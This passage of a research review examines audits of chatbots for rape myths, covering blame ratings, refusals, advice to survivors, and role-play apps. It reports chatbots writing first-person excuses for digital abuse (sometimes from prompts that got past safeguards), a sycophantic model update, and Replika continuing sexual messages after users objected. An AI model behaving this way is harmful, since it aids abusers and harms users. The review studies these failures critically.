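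### What a rating from a model means

On average, the models estimated the probability of guilt at about 64%, compared with 59% for the human jurors. Yet they returned guilty verdicts in only 21% of answers, compared with 49% for people. Whether models appear to side with the accuser more or less than people do therefore depends on whether an audit asks for a probability or a verdict. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models applied a higher standard of proof.

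Repeated answers from a model vary much less than answers from different people. On the 0–100 scale for guilt, the standard deviation was 2.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 11.8 for o1. For the human jurors it ranged from 22 to 32, depending on the version. The effect size d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, so a smaller spread inflates it. A three-point difference gives a d of about 1.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3 / 2.7) but only 0.12 for people whose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 (3 / 25). A "large" effect in a model audit can therefore be a change of only a few points.

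Thirty-two answers from one model are more like one person answering 32 times than like 32 people. Sun and colleagues also set the temperature to 1.0 for the OpenAI models and 0.5 for Claude, so part of Claude's consistency may come from the lower setting.

Ratings can also cluster at the end of a scale, as people's answers do on the older rape myth questionnaires. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) wrote three versions of a story in which Alicia meets Michael at a party. In the first, the party ends normally. In the second, he assaults her. In the third, she consents to sexual intimacy, then wants to stop, and he forces her to continue. Five models rated Alicia's trustworthiness and moral character on nine-point scales, and Liu combined the ratings into one score. Liu sought ten valid answers per version and stopped after 30 attempts.

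| Model | No assault | Assault, no earlier consent | Assault after earlier consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 8.2 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.0 | no valid answer | 9.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.9 | no valid answer | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.7 | no valid answer | no valid answer |

In the human experiment that Liu used for comparison, people rated the victim's character 0.9 points lower if she had consented at first. Liu concludes that none of the models penalised her for it, but only the two ChatGPT models allow that comparison, and all four of their scores for the assault versions are at the maximum of 9. This is somewhat encouraging, since an answer that condemned Alicia could not have scored 9. But the scale could miss differences in how two models assess her, and it measures her character rather than her responsibility.

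Models also use the same scale very differently. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Each model answered each question 50 times on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot gave a 1 every time, while DeepSeek V4-Flash gave a 7 every time. These three models showed no gender gap, but a small one could not have appeared because each model's answers were all at one end of the scale.

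The dilemma is very different from a case of sexual violence, and DeepSeek V4-Flash's 7 probably reflects the stakes in the question more than any view of abuse. AlphaGalileo's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* describes a similar tendency when models judge whom to trust. Their ratings were more rigid than people's and often more extreme.

### Refusals as missing answers

A refusal contains no victim blame, but it can leave a survivor's self-blame uncorrected. It also gives auditors no answer to assess, and the models in these audits did not refuse at random.

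In Bolzoni and Capraro's experiment, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 refused to answer, and all their refusals concerned female victims. Claude Fable 5 refused the question about abusing a woman 16 times out of 50. Its 34 answers averaged 4.79, compared with 5.06 for abusing a man, a gap of 0.27. If each refusal counts as "strongly disagree", the average for a woman falls to 3.58 and the gap grows to 1.48. A refusal may not amount to strong disagreement, but leaving refusals out made the model's responses in the two conditions look more alike than they were.

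The same problem affects Claude 4 Sonnet's place in Peleg-Koriat and colleagues' ranking. If it mainly refused the high-exposure cases, its score is based on milder ones, while the other models' scores include the cases most likely to prompt a rape myth. A fair comparison would use only the vignettes that all four models answered and report refusal rates separately.

Refusals can even depend on the detail that the auditor varies. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) asked models to write messages justifying digital abuse. They used 300 pairs of prompts that were identical except that the victim was either an intimate partner ("my wife") or someone less close ("a stranger"). ChatGPT 5.2 complied 4.4 times as often when the victim was a partner, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 10.8 times as often. The study favoured prompts that had already got past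 a model's safeguards, so these ratios don't describe ordinary use. Still, an audit that varies the relationship and drops refusals could average over different cases for partners and strangers.

Auditors must also decide what counts as a refusal. Lyu and colleagues counted a warning followed by the requested text as compliance. When they counted only text without a warning, the compliance rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 3.4% to 0.7%.

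### Wording, order and repeated runs

Repeating a prompt 50 times shows precisely how a model responds to that prompt, but not how it would respond to the same case in other words. Lyu and colleagues therefore wrote five versions of each of their 320 scenarios, swapping synonyms and making small changes in word order. An audit that ran ten wordings of a case five times each would show more about how a model responds to the case than one that ran a single wording 50 times.

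Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect a model's answers. Bolzoni and Capraro cite work by Kumar and colleagues in which irrelevant changes to a prompt's context weakened or removed the link between models' answers and gender stereotypes. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) found that models' legal judgements depended on the order of the material. In a blame audit, asking about the girl's behaviour before the boy's might change both ratings.

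Repeated runs are necessary because an average can hide how much a model's answers vary. Mistral Small 4 and Claude Fable 5 both averaged near the middle of Bolzoni and Capraro's scale. Claude Fable 5 gave nearly the same answer every time, while Mistral Small 4's answers ranged across almost the whole scale in three of the four conditions. If a model's blame ratings varied that much, two survivors who described the same assault could get opposite answers.

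Bolzoni and Capraro used only English and acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other languages. Translation can change what a question measures even when people answer it, as the AMMSA item about coffee after a night out showed.

An audit can also easily leave the genders of the people in a case fixed. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) swapped genders in posts whose writers had asked whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Making the other party a woman raised the odds of blaming the writer in all four models, from 2.7-fold in Qwen-32B to 9.2-fold in GPT-5 mini. Making the writer a woman lowered those odds. These were mostly everyday disputes, so the effect may differ in size for sexual violence.

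*Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* concludes from 475 posts that models may need stronger evidence to recognise a man as the victim of a woman's abuse. It did not compare the models' answers with expert judgements, so it can't show which answers were wrong. Dolev-Cohen's vignettes were about a girl, so low blame for her would not show that a model treats a boy equally well. In the Australian survey, boys were more likely than girls to have told an AI about such experiences.

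### Naming a risk and blaming the victim

When a man posts a intimate photo that a woman sent him, it is true that he could not have posted it if she had not sent it, but that doesn't make her responsible. Researchers who classify a model's answers will overstate how often it repeats rape myths if they count every mention of her behaviour as victim blame. If they count only open accusations, they will miss answers that discuss her choices at length and barely mention his.

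*Understanding Discussions of Sexual Assault in Young Women*, an analysis of posts on a peer support app, offers part of a solution. Its coding scheme covers 11 common rape myths, plus a category for other statements that shame the survivor and take blame away from the perpetrator. It includes posts in which the writer endorsed a myth about her own experience and posts in which she reported someone else saying it to her. Posts that debunked a myth got a separate code, so coders using such a scheme would not mistake "some people will say you shouldn't have sent it, and they are wrong" for agreement.

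The scheme doesn't settle how to code true statements about risk. Auditors could ask separately whether the girl's action made the abuse possible, whether she could have foreseen it, and whether she was at fault. A model could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the last. A single question about how far her behaviour "contributed" combines these questions, so a high rating could reflect either a causal observation or a moral judgement.

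According to Kahan, Grok's answers treated the girl's behaviour as a cause of the abuse and also gave her heavy responsibility. The case against GPT is less clear, because "some responsibility" for her behaviour could mean either causation or blame. GPT also suggested that the situation might resolve itself. This plays down the abuse and could discourage a girl from seeking help, but an audit that codes only blame would miss it because it blames nobody.

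### Models released since

By the time *Reproduced by the Machine* appeared in May 2026, Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. The ranking therefore covers older models, and a company's place in it may not be the same for its newer models.

In Bolzoni and Capraro's results, two models from one company differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 1.48 on the acceptability of abusing a woman and 7.00 on abusing a man. Claude Fable 5, released in June, averaged 4.79 and 5.06. Products built on related models also differed. Microsoft Copilot, which runs on a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, rejected every form of violence in every run, while GPT-5.5 rejected abusing a woman (1.04) but mostly accepted abusing a man (6.10). The model versions may differ, as may the standing instructions and filters that each company adds. Researchers who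 test a model through a programming interface, as Sun and colleagues did, may therefore get different answers than people using an app do.

Bolzoni and Capraro argue for repeated audits across many companies. For rape myths, such audits would also need to measure more than ratings of blame. Gemini performed best in both audits of online abuse, but when Lyu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 for messages in which an abuser justifies himself, it refused fewer than 1% of requests.

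## What chatbots write for survivors, for accused people and in sexual role-play

A chatbot's ratings of a victim's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7 may predict little about the advice, one-sided arguments and stories it writes, because these are different kinds of text. Few people ask a chatbot for such ratings. A survivor may ask whether what happened to her was rape, or how to lock an ex-boyfriend out of her email. An accused man may want help with his defence, and someone else may want a partner in a sexual fantasy.

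### Advice for survivors

Most of the evidence on advice is favourable. Marcantonio, Vowels and colleagues reviewed 40 studies of chatbots and intimate partner or sexual violence in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (2026). In 26 studies, researchers had built or planned a chatbot to address such violence. The other 14 tested how general systems, from voice assistants such as Siri to ChatGPT, responded to questions or comments about it. Marcantonio and colleagues conclude that the newer systems mostly gave accurate answers in line with the research.

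Responses to disclosures of rape have changed greatly since the early voice assistants. In 2016, Miner and colleagues told four phone assistants about a rape, and only Microsoft's Cortana referred the user to a hotline. The others offered a web search or failed to recognise the statement, although Siri and Google Now responded with concern to statements about suicide. In 2023, Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT three disclosures of rape or abuse. All three answers were evidence-based, and two named a source of help, such as a national hotline.

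Cadinete and colleagues (2024) had two gynaecologists grade ChatGPT's answers about partner violence from 1 (comprehensive) to 4 (inaccurate). Every answer got a 1. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists' own question-and-answer page averaged 1.29 but was easier to read.

Some answers contradict rape myths outright. Ricon (2025) gave four models a story in which a boy forces sex on his girlfriend after she tells him to stop. ChatGPT answered that it was not her fault and she had done nothing wrong. Claude called it a clear case of sexual assault and added that a person can withdraw consent at any time. Gemini also called it assault and urged her to tell a trusted adult. Llama's answer was vaguer and referred only to her boundaries and her right to feel safe.

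Dolev-Cohen and Henry (2025) compared GPT-4 with Israeli teachers, using four stories of abuse and one of consensual sexting. Some teachers partly blamed the victims, but GPT-4 did not. GPT-4 also recognised online grooming as abuse, while only 16.3% of the teachers did. However, Dolev-Cohen's later audit found that GPT's answers put some responsibility on an abused girl.

Vowels and Marcantonio (2025) compared how four models and experts on sexual violence judged stories about sexual encounters. The models agreed with the experts when a person in the story had clearly consented or refused. But when the story involved drinking, going along with unwanted sex or later regret, the models often labelled the encounter consensual where the experts saw possible coercion or harm.

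Such a label is not always a myth, because people can regret sex they agreed to. But a survivor who asks a chatbot whether she was raped probably has an unclear case, since someone attacked by a stranger seldom needs to ask. An answer that wrongly calls the encounter consensual repeats the "it wasn't really rape" myth to the person it is most likely to harm.

A sympathetic answer can also leave a rape myth unchallenged. In another study in the review, Marcantonio and others tested My AI, the chatbot built into Snapchat. When they wrote that sex with someone had not felt okay, it replied sympathetically and suggested talking to a friend or a professional, but never raised the possibility of assault. When the question used the word "assault", My AI acknowledged that sex under pressure or without consent could be assault, so users who already had the word got a clearer answer.

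Marcantonio and colleagues point out that researchers write clear questions, while survivors' questions can be broad or vague. They also found that few researchers had measured whether the answers changed anyone's knowledge, attitudes or behaviour. None of the models dates from 2026, and newer ones may handle unclear cases better.

### Unsafe advice and myth-consistent advice

A chatbot's answer can fail a survivor even if it contains no rape myths. Prakash and colleagues (2026), in a USENIX Security paper, assessed chatbots' answers about technology-facilitated abuse, such as spyware on a phone, an ex who tracks someone's location or an abuser who controls their accounts. The main result is the title of NYU Tandon's announcement, *AI Chatbots Often Give Unsafe or Incomplete Advice to Survivors*.

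If a chatbot advised a woman to delete a tracking app at once, this could alert the abuser and destroy evidence, but an audit of rape myths would pass the answer because it doesn't suggest that she brought the tracking on herself. An audit of technical safety would pass an answer that correctly explained how to change every password and then remarked that she should never have shared them.

Several studies in Marcantonio and colleagues' review found incomplete advice of this kind. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT-3.5 more than 500 stories, and in about 91% of cases it correctly identified whether the story described partner violence. It had some difficulty with sexual assault and was less consistent in offering practical next steps, such as a safety plan. Sanz Urquijo and colleagues (2025) tested three systems on messages from women affected by violence and found that none dealt adequately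 with privacy, which is a serious gap if the abuser can read the woman's phone, though unrelated to blame.

Incomplete advice comes closer to a myth on teenage sexting. In *Examining Conservative Attitudes in AI Conversations About Teen Sexting*, Ricon and Cohen (2025) gave a chatbot a questionnaire and then asked it more questions in conversation. Its answers covered the basics of consent. They also dwelt on the risks of sexting, often linked it to crimes such as child pornography, and presented it as far riskier for girls than for boys.

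Ricon and Cohen see a conservative bias in these answers. Some of the emphasis on risk seems fair, because nude images of minors are illegal in many countries even when the minor took them. It is more worrying that the answers did not show how a teenager's initial willingness differs from non-consensual sharing, because the myth that "she should never have taken the picture" depends on confusing the two.

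Like advice about drinking, a warning not to send photos can, on its own, sound like blame to a girl whose photo is already going round her school. Ricon and Cohen tested only one chatbot, from 2024 or earlier, so their results show one way advice can go wrong but little about how often that happens today.

### Ten reasons to doubt the accuser

A chatbot's suggestion that a complainant may be lying is easier to justify than usual when it is helping a defence lawyer, whose job includes looking for weaknesses in the accusation. In *The biased co-counsel*, Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos (2026) had ChatGPT, running GPT-5, act as an experienced Greek defence lawyer with a client accused of rape. In the invented case, the client and the complainant already knew each other and had been drinking, the complainant reported late, and there was no immediate physical evidence.

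Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos ran the request 90 times, each in a new conversation. They changed only the complainant's identity, with 30 runs each for a woman, a man and a transgender woman. Among other things, they asked for ten possible reasons for a false or exaggerated allegation. Alcohol and faulty memory, regret, reputation and outside pressure came up for all three complainants. The wording of other motives varied sharply between them. This table shows the number of answers out of 30.

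| Motive mentioned | Woman | Man | Transgender woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from partner or family | 28 | 18 | 12 |
| Damaging the accused's career | 8 | 26 | 10 |
| Money or a civil claim | 4 | 22 | 9 |
| Activism or social justice | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Validating an identity, or coping | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| Revenge | 12 | 24 | 14 |

The model was told to give reasons why the allegation might be false, so its use of the "she lied" myth shows only that it followed instructions. But it was not told to give activism as a motive when the complainant was transgender, or money when he was a man. Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos rightly treat these differences as their main finding.

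The counts are less informative about how much weight each motive carried. Each answer could list up to ten motives, so a count of 28 means that family pressure was nearly always on the list. It doesn't show that pressure was the dominant explanation, though Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos call it that. Mentioning the word "transgender" may also have steered the answers towards identity. They suggest testing this by comparing "woman" with "cis woman".

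The request also asked for facts that might affect how coherent the story seemed to a judge. When the complainant was a woman, 29 of the 30 answers mentioned signs that she had carried on as normal, such as keeping to her routine or using emojis in messages. When she was a transgender woman, 26 mentioned changes in her story and 24 mentioned advice from activists or other third parties. The idea that a real rape victim could not behave normally afterwards is a stereotype, and the model produced it in response to a fairly open question.

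Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos also criticise GPT-5's legal reasoning. Since 2019, Greek law has made sex without consent a crime even if the attacker used no force, yet the answers relied on the absence of injuries. They acknowledge that the request had told the model to consider the lack of injuries. They also write that the model ignored scientific evidence such as toxicology, although their results show toxicology in nearly every list of missing facts. They did not ask human defence lawyers to prepare the same case, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 relied on stereotypes more than a lawyer would.

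### Messages that justify abuse

Lyu and colleagues requested messages that are harder to defend, in which a perpetrator justifies digital abuse to the victim in the first person. The abuse was sharing intimate images, tracking her phone or accounts, sending repeated sexual messages, or making threats. The scenarios also varied the relationship, whether she had ever consented, and how she had objected, from going silent to blocking him or consulting a lawyer.

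Lyu and colleagues sent the same 1,600 prompts to six systems on 21 December 2025.

| System | Refused | Wrote it with a warning | Wrote it without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 2512 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 3 | 3 | 1,594 |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 6 | 5 | 1,589 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 13 | 1,573 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 1,458 | 68 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,546 | 43 | 11 |

The texts repeatedly played down the harm, shifted responsibility or appealed to what a partner is entitled to. Researchers on partner violence have long documented abusive men making the same excuses.

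ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most requests, but they complied far more often when the victim was the man's partner. Across the full set of prompts, ChatGPT 5.2 complied with 15.3% of those about a wife or live-in partner and 19.1% of those about another long-term partner, compared with 3.4% of those about a stranger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 30 of the 320 prompts about a wife or live-in partner and one of the 320 about a stranger.

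Lyu and colleagues connect this to the legal tradition of treating violence at home as a private matter. They offer two possible explanations. Harmless and harmful messages between partners may be hard to separate in the training text, or words such as "wife" may be associated with reconciliation and legitimate authority. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

The type of abuse also matters. About 37 of the 54 texts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 justified tracking or monitoring. Couples often share their locations by agreement, so a request to track a wife's phone may look more ordinary than it is. ChatGPT 5.2 rarely justified sharing intimate images, even when the victim was a partner. The partner effect is therefore better evidence about control and harassment than about myths about leaked photos.

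The chatbots complied less often when the woman had objected more strongly, though the decline was not always steady. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 29 justifications when she had only gone silent or avoided the man, and one when she had blocked him, reported him or consulted a lawyer. Lyu and colleagues report that ChatGPT 5.2's compliance fell from 20.5% to 9.0% between the same two levels. If these percentages cover all 400 prompts at each level, they account for 118 of its 142 texts, leaving 24 for the two levels in between, where she had expressed discomfort or told him to stop. Its compliance would then have averaged about 3% at those two levels and risen again when she took action against him.

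When Lyu and colleagues added a short preface stating that the request would be judged under the European Union's directive on violence against women, all six systems, including the four permissive ones, refused nearly everything. Few users would add such a preface, especially men looking for an excuse, but a company could add one to its chatbot's standing instructions.

### Whether a requested argument is an endorsement

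An argument that a chatbot writes on request is weak evidence of what it would write when asked for advice. In follow-up messages, Lyu and colleagues told ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a justification they had written was harmful, and the chatbots agreed every time. But when the researchers sent the original prompts again in new conversations, on the same day and a week later, at least 96% produced a justification again. Neither the justification nor the agreement that it was harmful looks like a settled position, since each gave the user what the latest message asked for.

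A justification that contains a rape myth counts as myth-consistent output, regardless of why the model wrote it. But an audit that asks for myths and then counts them mainly measures compliance. Separating what the prompt asked for from what the model added is more informative. Lyu and colleagues got the excuses they asked for. Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos asked for motives for lying, and GPT-5 added the link between a transgender woman and activism.

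The warnings complicate this separation. In the 43 texts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote with a warning, it typically condemned the behaviour, then redescribed it as care or openness between partners, and finally gave the man his justification. A coder could fairly record such a text as both rejecting and excusing the abuse, and the man who asked for it can delete the first paragraph and send the rest.

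Whether a chatbot endorses what it writes may matter less than the reader's situation. An accused man who asks for ten reasons why a woman might have lied has a strong motive to believe at least one of them, while a lawyer who asks for the same list may only want to know which arguments to prepare. A message that justifies abuse is also read by the woman who receives it, who may never have used a chatbot and has no way of knowing that one wrote it.

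Lyu and colleagues argue that abusers once had to think up their own excuses and can now get fluent ones with almost no effort. This is plausible for a long, patient message to a partner who is thinking of leaving, but less convincing for the usual excuses, which are short and familiar, and which abusive men seem always to have had. Lyu and colleagues tested whether the systems would write the messages, and acknowledge that they did not test whether anyone would use or believe them.

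### Role-play apps

On companion and role-play apps, users talk to a character, often one that another user has made. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), the report behind Durham University's warning about role-plays of rape, distinguishes four ways chatbots can be involved in violence against women and girls. A chatbot can start the abuse, help a user commit it, act it out in a role-play, or make it seem normal by approving of it or playing it down.

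Their examples of role-play include Chub AI, a site that advertises itself as uncensored and offers "rape" among the first suggested labels for a new character. When the writer Laura Bates introduced a rape scene on an app called EVA AI, the character said no, but the app continued the scene. Character.AI's published rules prohibit pornography and sexual harassment, but McGlynn and colleagues found no rule on rape or incest in stories.

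The researchers gathered the report's examples to map possible harms. Their search found 2,345 records, from which they kept 16 studies. Six of these concerned a single app, Replika, nine used data from 2023 or earlier, and only five had been peer reviewed. The researchers added press investigations, tests by campaign groups, their own screenshots and 15 interviews with experts. They did not interview survivors because five months was too short to do so safely.

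These examples show that the apps can produce such scenes, but not how often they do. The testers chose apps they suspected and usually started the scene themselves, and a test that ends in a refusal is less likely to make the news. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, found more than 10,000 characters on such sites that were labelled as sexualised minors or took part in role-play about them. That number is alarming, but it doesn't measure how often such scenes occur in conversations.

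McGlynn and colleagues left out studies of chatbots that support victims, while Marcantonio and colleagues left out studies of people using chatbots to cause harm. Someone who read only one of these reviews would get a one-sided view. The reviews are compatible, since ChatGPT can give a survivor sound advice while a character on Chub AI acts out a rape.

In one of the 16 studies, a paper accepted in 2024, Sarah Wyer and Sue Black gave an earlier ChatGPT model an unfinished sentence about women. The model generated text calling women arrogant about rape, putting a woman's chance of being raped at one in a million or less, and claiming that women accuse any man they suspect. The prompt had not mentioned rape, so the myths came from the model. McGlynn and colleagues take the passage as a sign of what underlies chatbot conversations in general, but it is weak evidence about current models because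 their makers have since tuned them heavily on this subject.

Their argument about sycophancy has more recent support. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger, although sycophancy was against OpenAI's guidelines. The company started to withdraw the update three days later. McGlynn and colleagues infer that a model trained this way may also agree with a user who excuses rape. The inference is reasonable, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention rape myths.

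They recommend, among other measures, a new criminal offence of deploying a dangerous chatbot. Evidence that the apps produce these scenes does not settle whether lawmakers should act before anyone has shown an effect on users' attitudes.

### Complaints about Replika

Replika users have complained that the chatbot itself makes sexual advances. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English reviews of the app posted on the Google Play Store from September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews, then used software to select the negative ones, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Two people checked the flagged reviews and kept 800.

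Of the 800 reviews, 177 (22.1%) described a chatbot that kept up its sexual behaviour, often after the user had objected. Another 106 (13.2%) mentioned unwanted requests for photos or unwanted images, and 85 (10.6%) described failed safety measures, such as the chatbot ignoring a command to stop or a setting that made it a friend rather than a lover. In 93 reviews (11.6%), users complained of sexual messages that seemed designed to sell them something. Reviewers often wanted a friend or a kind of therapist, and many described disgust or distress.

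The 800 reviews are good evidence that many users were harassed and of what it was like, though the app has changed since 2023. The share of users who were harassed can't be calculated by dividing 800 by 154,315 (about 0.5%), because most users never write a review, and those who do may be unusually angry or unusually pleased. The filters also removed some real complaints. Namvarpour and colleagues dropped reviews of more than 68 tokens (words or parts of words), which probably included some of the most detailed accounts. They looked for false alarms among the reviews GPT-3.5 Turbo had flagged, but did not look for missed complaints among the remaining 34,000 or so.

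Few of these complaints are about a chatbot stating a belief about rape. But a chatbot that continues after a refusal acts as though "no" did not count, which is consistent with rape myths. The user is the target of these messages rather than an onlooker, and McGlynn and colleagues note that many targets may be men and boys, who use companion apps more. A boy who learns to put up with unwanted sexual messages from an app might come to see them as normal, or he might learn how unpleasant they are to receive. The reviews suggest that at least some users learned how unpleasant they are.

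### When fiction carries a myth

A rape scene doesn't have to contain a rape myth, since a novel can describe a rape at length and leave no doubt that the victim refused and that the rapist is to blame. If auditors counted every rape scene as myth-consistent, they would include much of the serious fiction about sexual violence, some of it written by survivors.

The examples in McGlynn and colleagues' report differ in whether they repeat rape myths. The EVA AI character kept refusing, so the scene presented the rape as rape. In a test by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families, a tester posing as a 14-year-old told an AI companion that they had blacked out during simulated violence. The companion replied that it had been too absorbed in making the user feel good to notice. This is the "he did not mean it" excuse, written for a user who appeared to be a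 child. A character who refuses at first and then enjoys the assault would repeat another myth, that women secretly want to be forced.

McGlynn and colleagues object to all such scenes, whatever the wording, because the app treats refusal as part of the story and lets the user rehearse ignoring it. This objection has some force, because a user of a role-play app may write the rapist's part and get an answer to every move, rather than watching a character commit rape as a reader of a novel does. But the objection concerns the effect of practice on the user, and it would apply even to a scene that contained no rape myth.

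An auditor could therefore record how a scene treats a refusal, for example as real, as part of a game that the characters agreed on beforehand, or as reluctance that turns into pleasure. The auditor could also record whether the chatbot ever steps out of the story. This matters most on companion apps, where it is hard to tell where the story ends. In a study that McGlynn and colleagues cite, Replika answered leading questions about rape by agreeing that it would be exciting, and one reply began with a smile written as a stage direction. The user might have taken this as a line in a fantasy or as a friend's opinion, and Replika has no separate narrator to make clear which it was.

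## Whether exposure to a rape myth changes judgement: experiments without chatbots

Psychologists have used news articles, courtroom arguments, invented survey results and videos to test whether excuses for rape, like those a chatbot might give, can change what people think. When they randomly assign people to different material, they can separate its effect from the beliefs those people already held.

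A myth could influence people by acting as a schema, a ready-made story that they use to fill the gaps in an unclear case. It could also set a norm by leading people to think that most others believe it. If people believe a myth because they lack a fact, a correction that supplies the fact should weaken the belief.

### News coverage of the Kobe Bryant case

In 2003 a woman in Colorado accused the basketball player Kobe Bryant of sexual assault. He said she had consented. *Prevalence and Effects of Rape Myths in Print Journalism* (Franiuk, Seefelt and colleagues, 2008) examined 156 articles about the case and found that 65% endorsed at least one rape myth. The most common myth was that the accuser was lying, which appeared in 42% of the articles. Only 13 articles countered any myth.

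In the summer of 2004, before prosecutors dropped the charges, the researchers gave 62 students one of two invented articles. One had 11 statements endorsing rape myths, including that the woman had flirted with Bryant and expected him to make a move. The other had nine statements rebutting such myths, such as that expecting a move does not mean wanting sex. The students rated Bryant's guilt from 1 (definitely not guilty) to 7 (definitely guilty) before and after reading.

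The average rating fell from 3.94 to 3.25 among students who read the myths and rose from 4.20 to 4.48 among those who read the rebuttals. The difference between the two groups after reading was large (d of about 1.0). Students who read the myths also thought it more likely that the woman was lying (4.48 against 3.79 out of 7).

This is the clearest evidence that a text full of rape myths can change a verdict. But the article also made claims about what the woman had done that evening, so students who lowered their rating may have been responding to what looked like new evidence. Both groups felt better informed about the physical evidence afterwards. Students also answered the same question before and after reading the article, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly (a demand effect). Most real articles contained far fewer myths; the average was 1.66.

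In a separate experiment, Franiuk, Seefelt and Vandello (2008), in *Prevalence of Rape Myths in Headlines and their Effects on Attitudes*, tested a weaker form of exposure by having 154 students read headlines about the case that either did or did not endorse rape myths. Men who read the myth-endorsing headlines were less likely to think Bryant guilty than men who read the others. They also agreed more with attitudes that support rape in general, so the effect went beyond this case. Neither experiment followed the students up, so the changes may have lasted only minutes.

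### Myths argued in court

Klement, Sagarin and Skowronski (2018, *Accusers Lie and Other Myths*) ran four experiments with American undergraduates and found that exposure to rape myths had almost no effect on their judgements. The students acted as jurors and read about Erika, who invites Robert home after dinner. When he tries to kiss her, she laughs uncomfortably and pushes him away. He then rapes her while she freezes.

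A control group read only that the case went to trial. A second group read that the defence used a rape myth, and a third read that the prosecution debunked one. In both of these accounts, the opposing side disputed the argument.

The myth differed between experiments. In one, either a defence expert testified that 50–90% of rape allegations are false, or a prosecution expert put the figure at 2–10%. In another, the defence argued that the case did not fit the typical idea of rape because Robert and Erika knew each other and she had a history of promiscuity. The remaining experiments reversed the roles, so that Erika raped Robert. In these, the defence argued that his erection showed consent, or that the case did not look like a typical rape of a man. The table gives the accused's average guilt ratings, from 1 to 10.

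| Accuser and argument | Students | Control | Myth | Debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman; rate of false allegations | 97 | 8.23 | 7.80 | 7.76 |
| Woman; "typical" rape | 84 | 8.17 | 7.68 | 8.21 |
| Man; meaning of an erection | 98 | 6.77 | 6.51 | 7.34 |
| Man; "typical" rape | 116 | 5.71 | 7.43 | 5.79 |

Only the last row shows a statistically significant difference, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if the myth had persuaded students. Those who read the myth thought Erika more likely to be guilty and found Robert more credible. The only other significant difference between the groups was in the third experiment, where students who read that erections are automatic rated Robert's pleasure lower than the control group did (2.87 against 4.46 out of 10).

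The four experiments included 27 such comparisons, so one or two would probably reach significance by chance. Klement and colleagues suspect that chance explains all three.

The two groups' guilt ratings were almost identical, at 7.80 and 7.76, even though the experts made very different claims about false allegations. A juror who believed the defence's expert would start out thinking that an accusation is at least as likely to be false as true, while one who believed the prosecution's expert would start out at least 90% sure that it is true. The students may have distrusted both experts, or seen no connection between a general statistic and what Robert did to Erika.

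Despite these null results, the arguments may have had an effect that the experiments were too small to detect. With roughly 30 students in each group, an experiment would reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.7 or larger. Klement and colleagues also tested whether the groups were equivalent, and could not show that they were.

The students' own acceptance of rape myths mattered much more. Its correlation with blaming the accuser ranged from 0.51 to 0.79 across the four experiments. In the first two, the students had filled in the myth questionnaire at least two weeks before they read the case. When Klement asked participants in a further study to explain how they had assigned blame, none mentioned the arguments of the defence or the prosecution.

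One likely reason the Bryant article changed verdicts when the courtroom arguments did not is that nobody contradicted the article, while the jurors always learned that the other side disagreed. Readers may also expect lawyers and their experts to be partisan. The article was also longer and contained many more myths. Timing is a less likely explanation, because Klement got similar results in a follow-up that put the arguments before the story.

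A chatbot's answer is more like the article in that usually no opposing lawyer replies to it. But this is only an analogy, and neither experiment tested whether people trust a chatbot as they would a newspaper.

### Small changes in wording

A text can shift judgement without stating a myth. Morlat, Limniou and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Blame*, gave 202 adults in England two short stories about John, who meets Alice in a bar and carries on after she refuses him. In one story he grabs her, and in the other he buys her shots of whisky so he can go further. Each story ended either with John kissing and touching her or with the two of them kissing and touching "each other".

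Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the outcome was a sexual assault. In the story with physical force, the average was 6.70 when John was the one acting and 5.60 when the wording was mutual, a d of about 1. In the story with alcohol, the averages were 6.34 and 5.91. (One sentence in the conclusions states the direction of this result the wrong way round.)

The wording had no clear effect on victim blame. With physical force, blame averaged 1.87 for the mutual wording and 1.64 for the other wording. This difference did not meet the stricter significance threshold that Morlat and colleagues set because they ran several tests. With alcohol, the averages were 1.92 and 1.71, and the difference was also not significant. Because blame was close to the bottom of the scale, a floor effect could have hidden part of a real difference.

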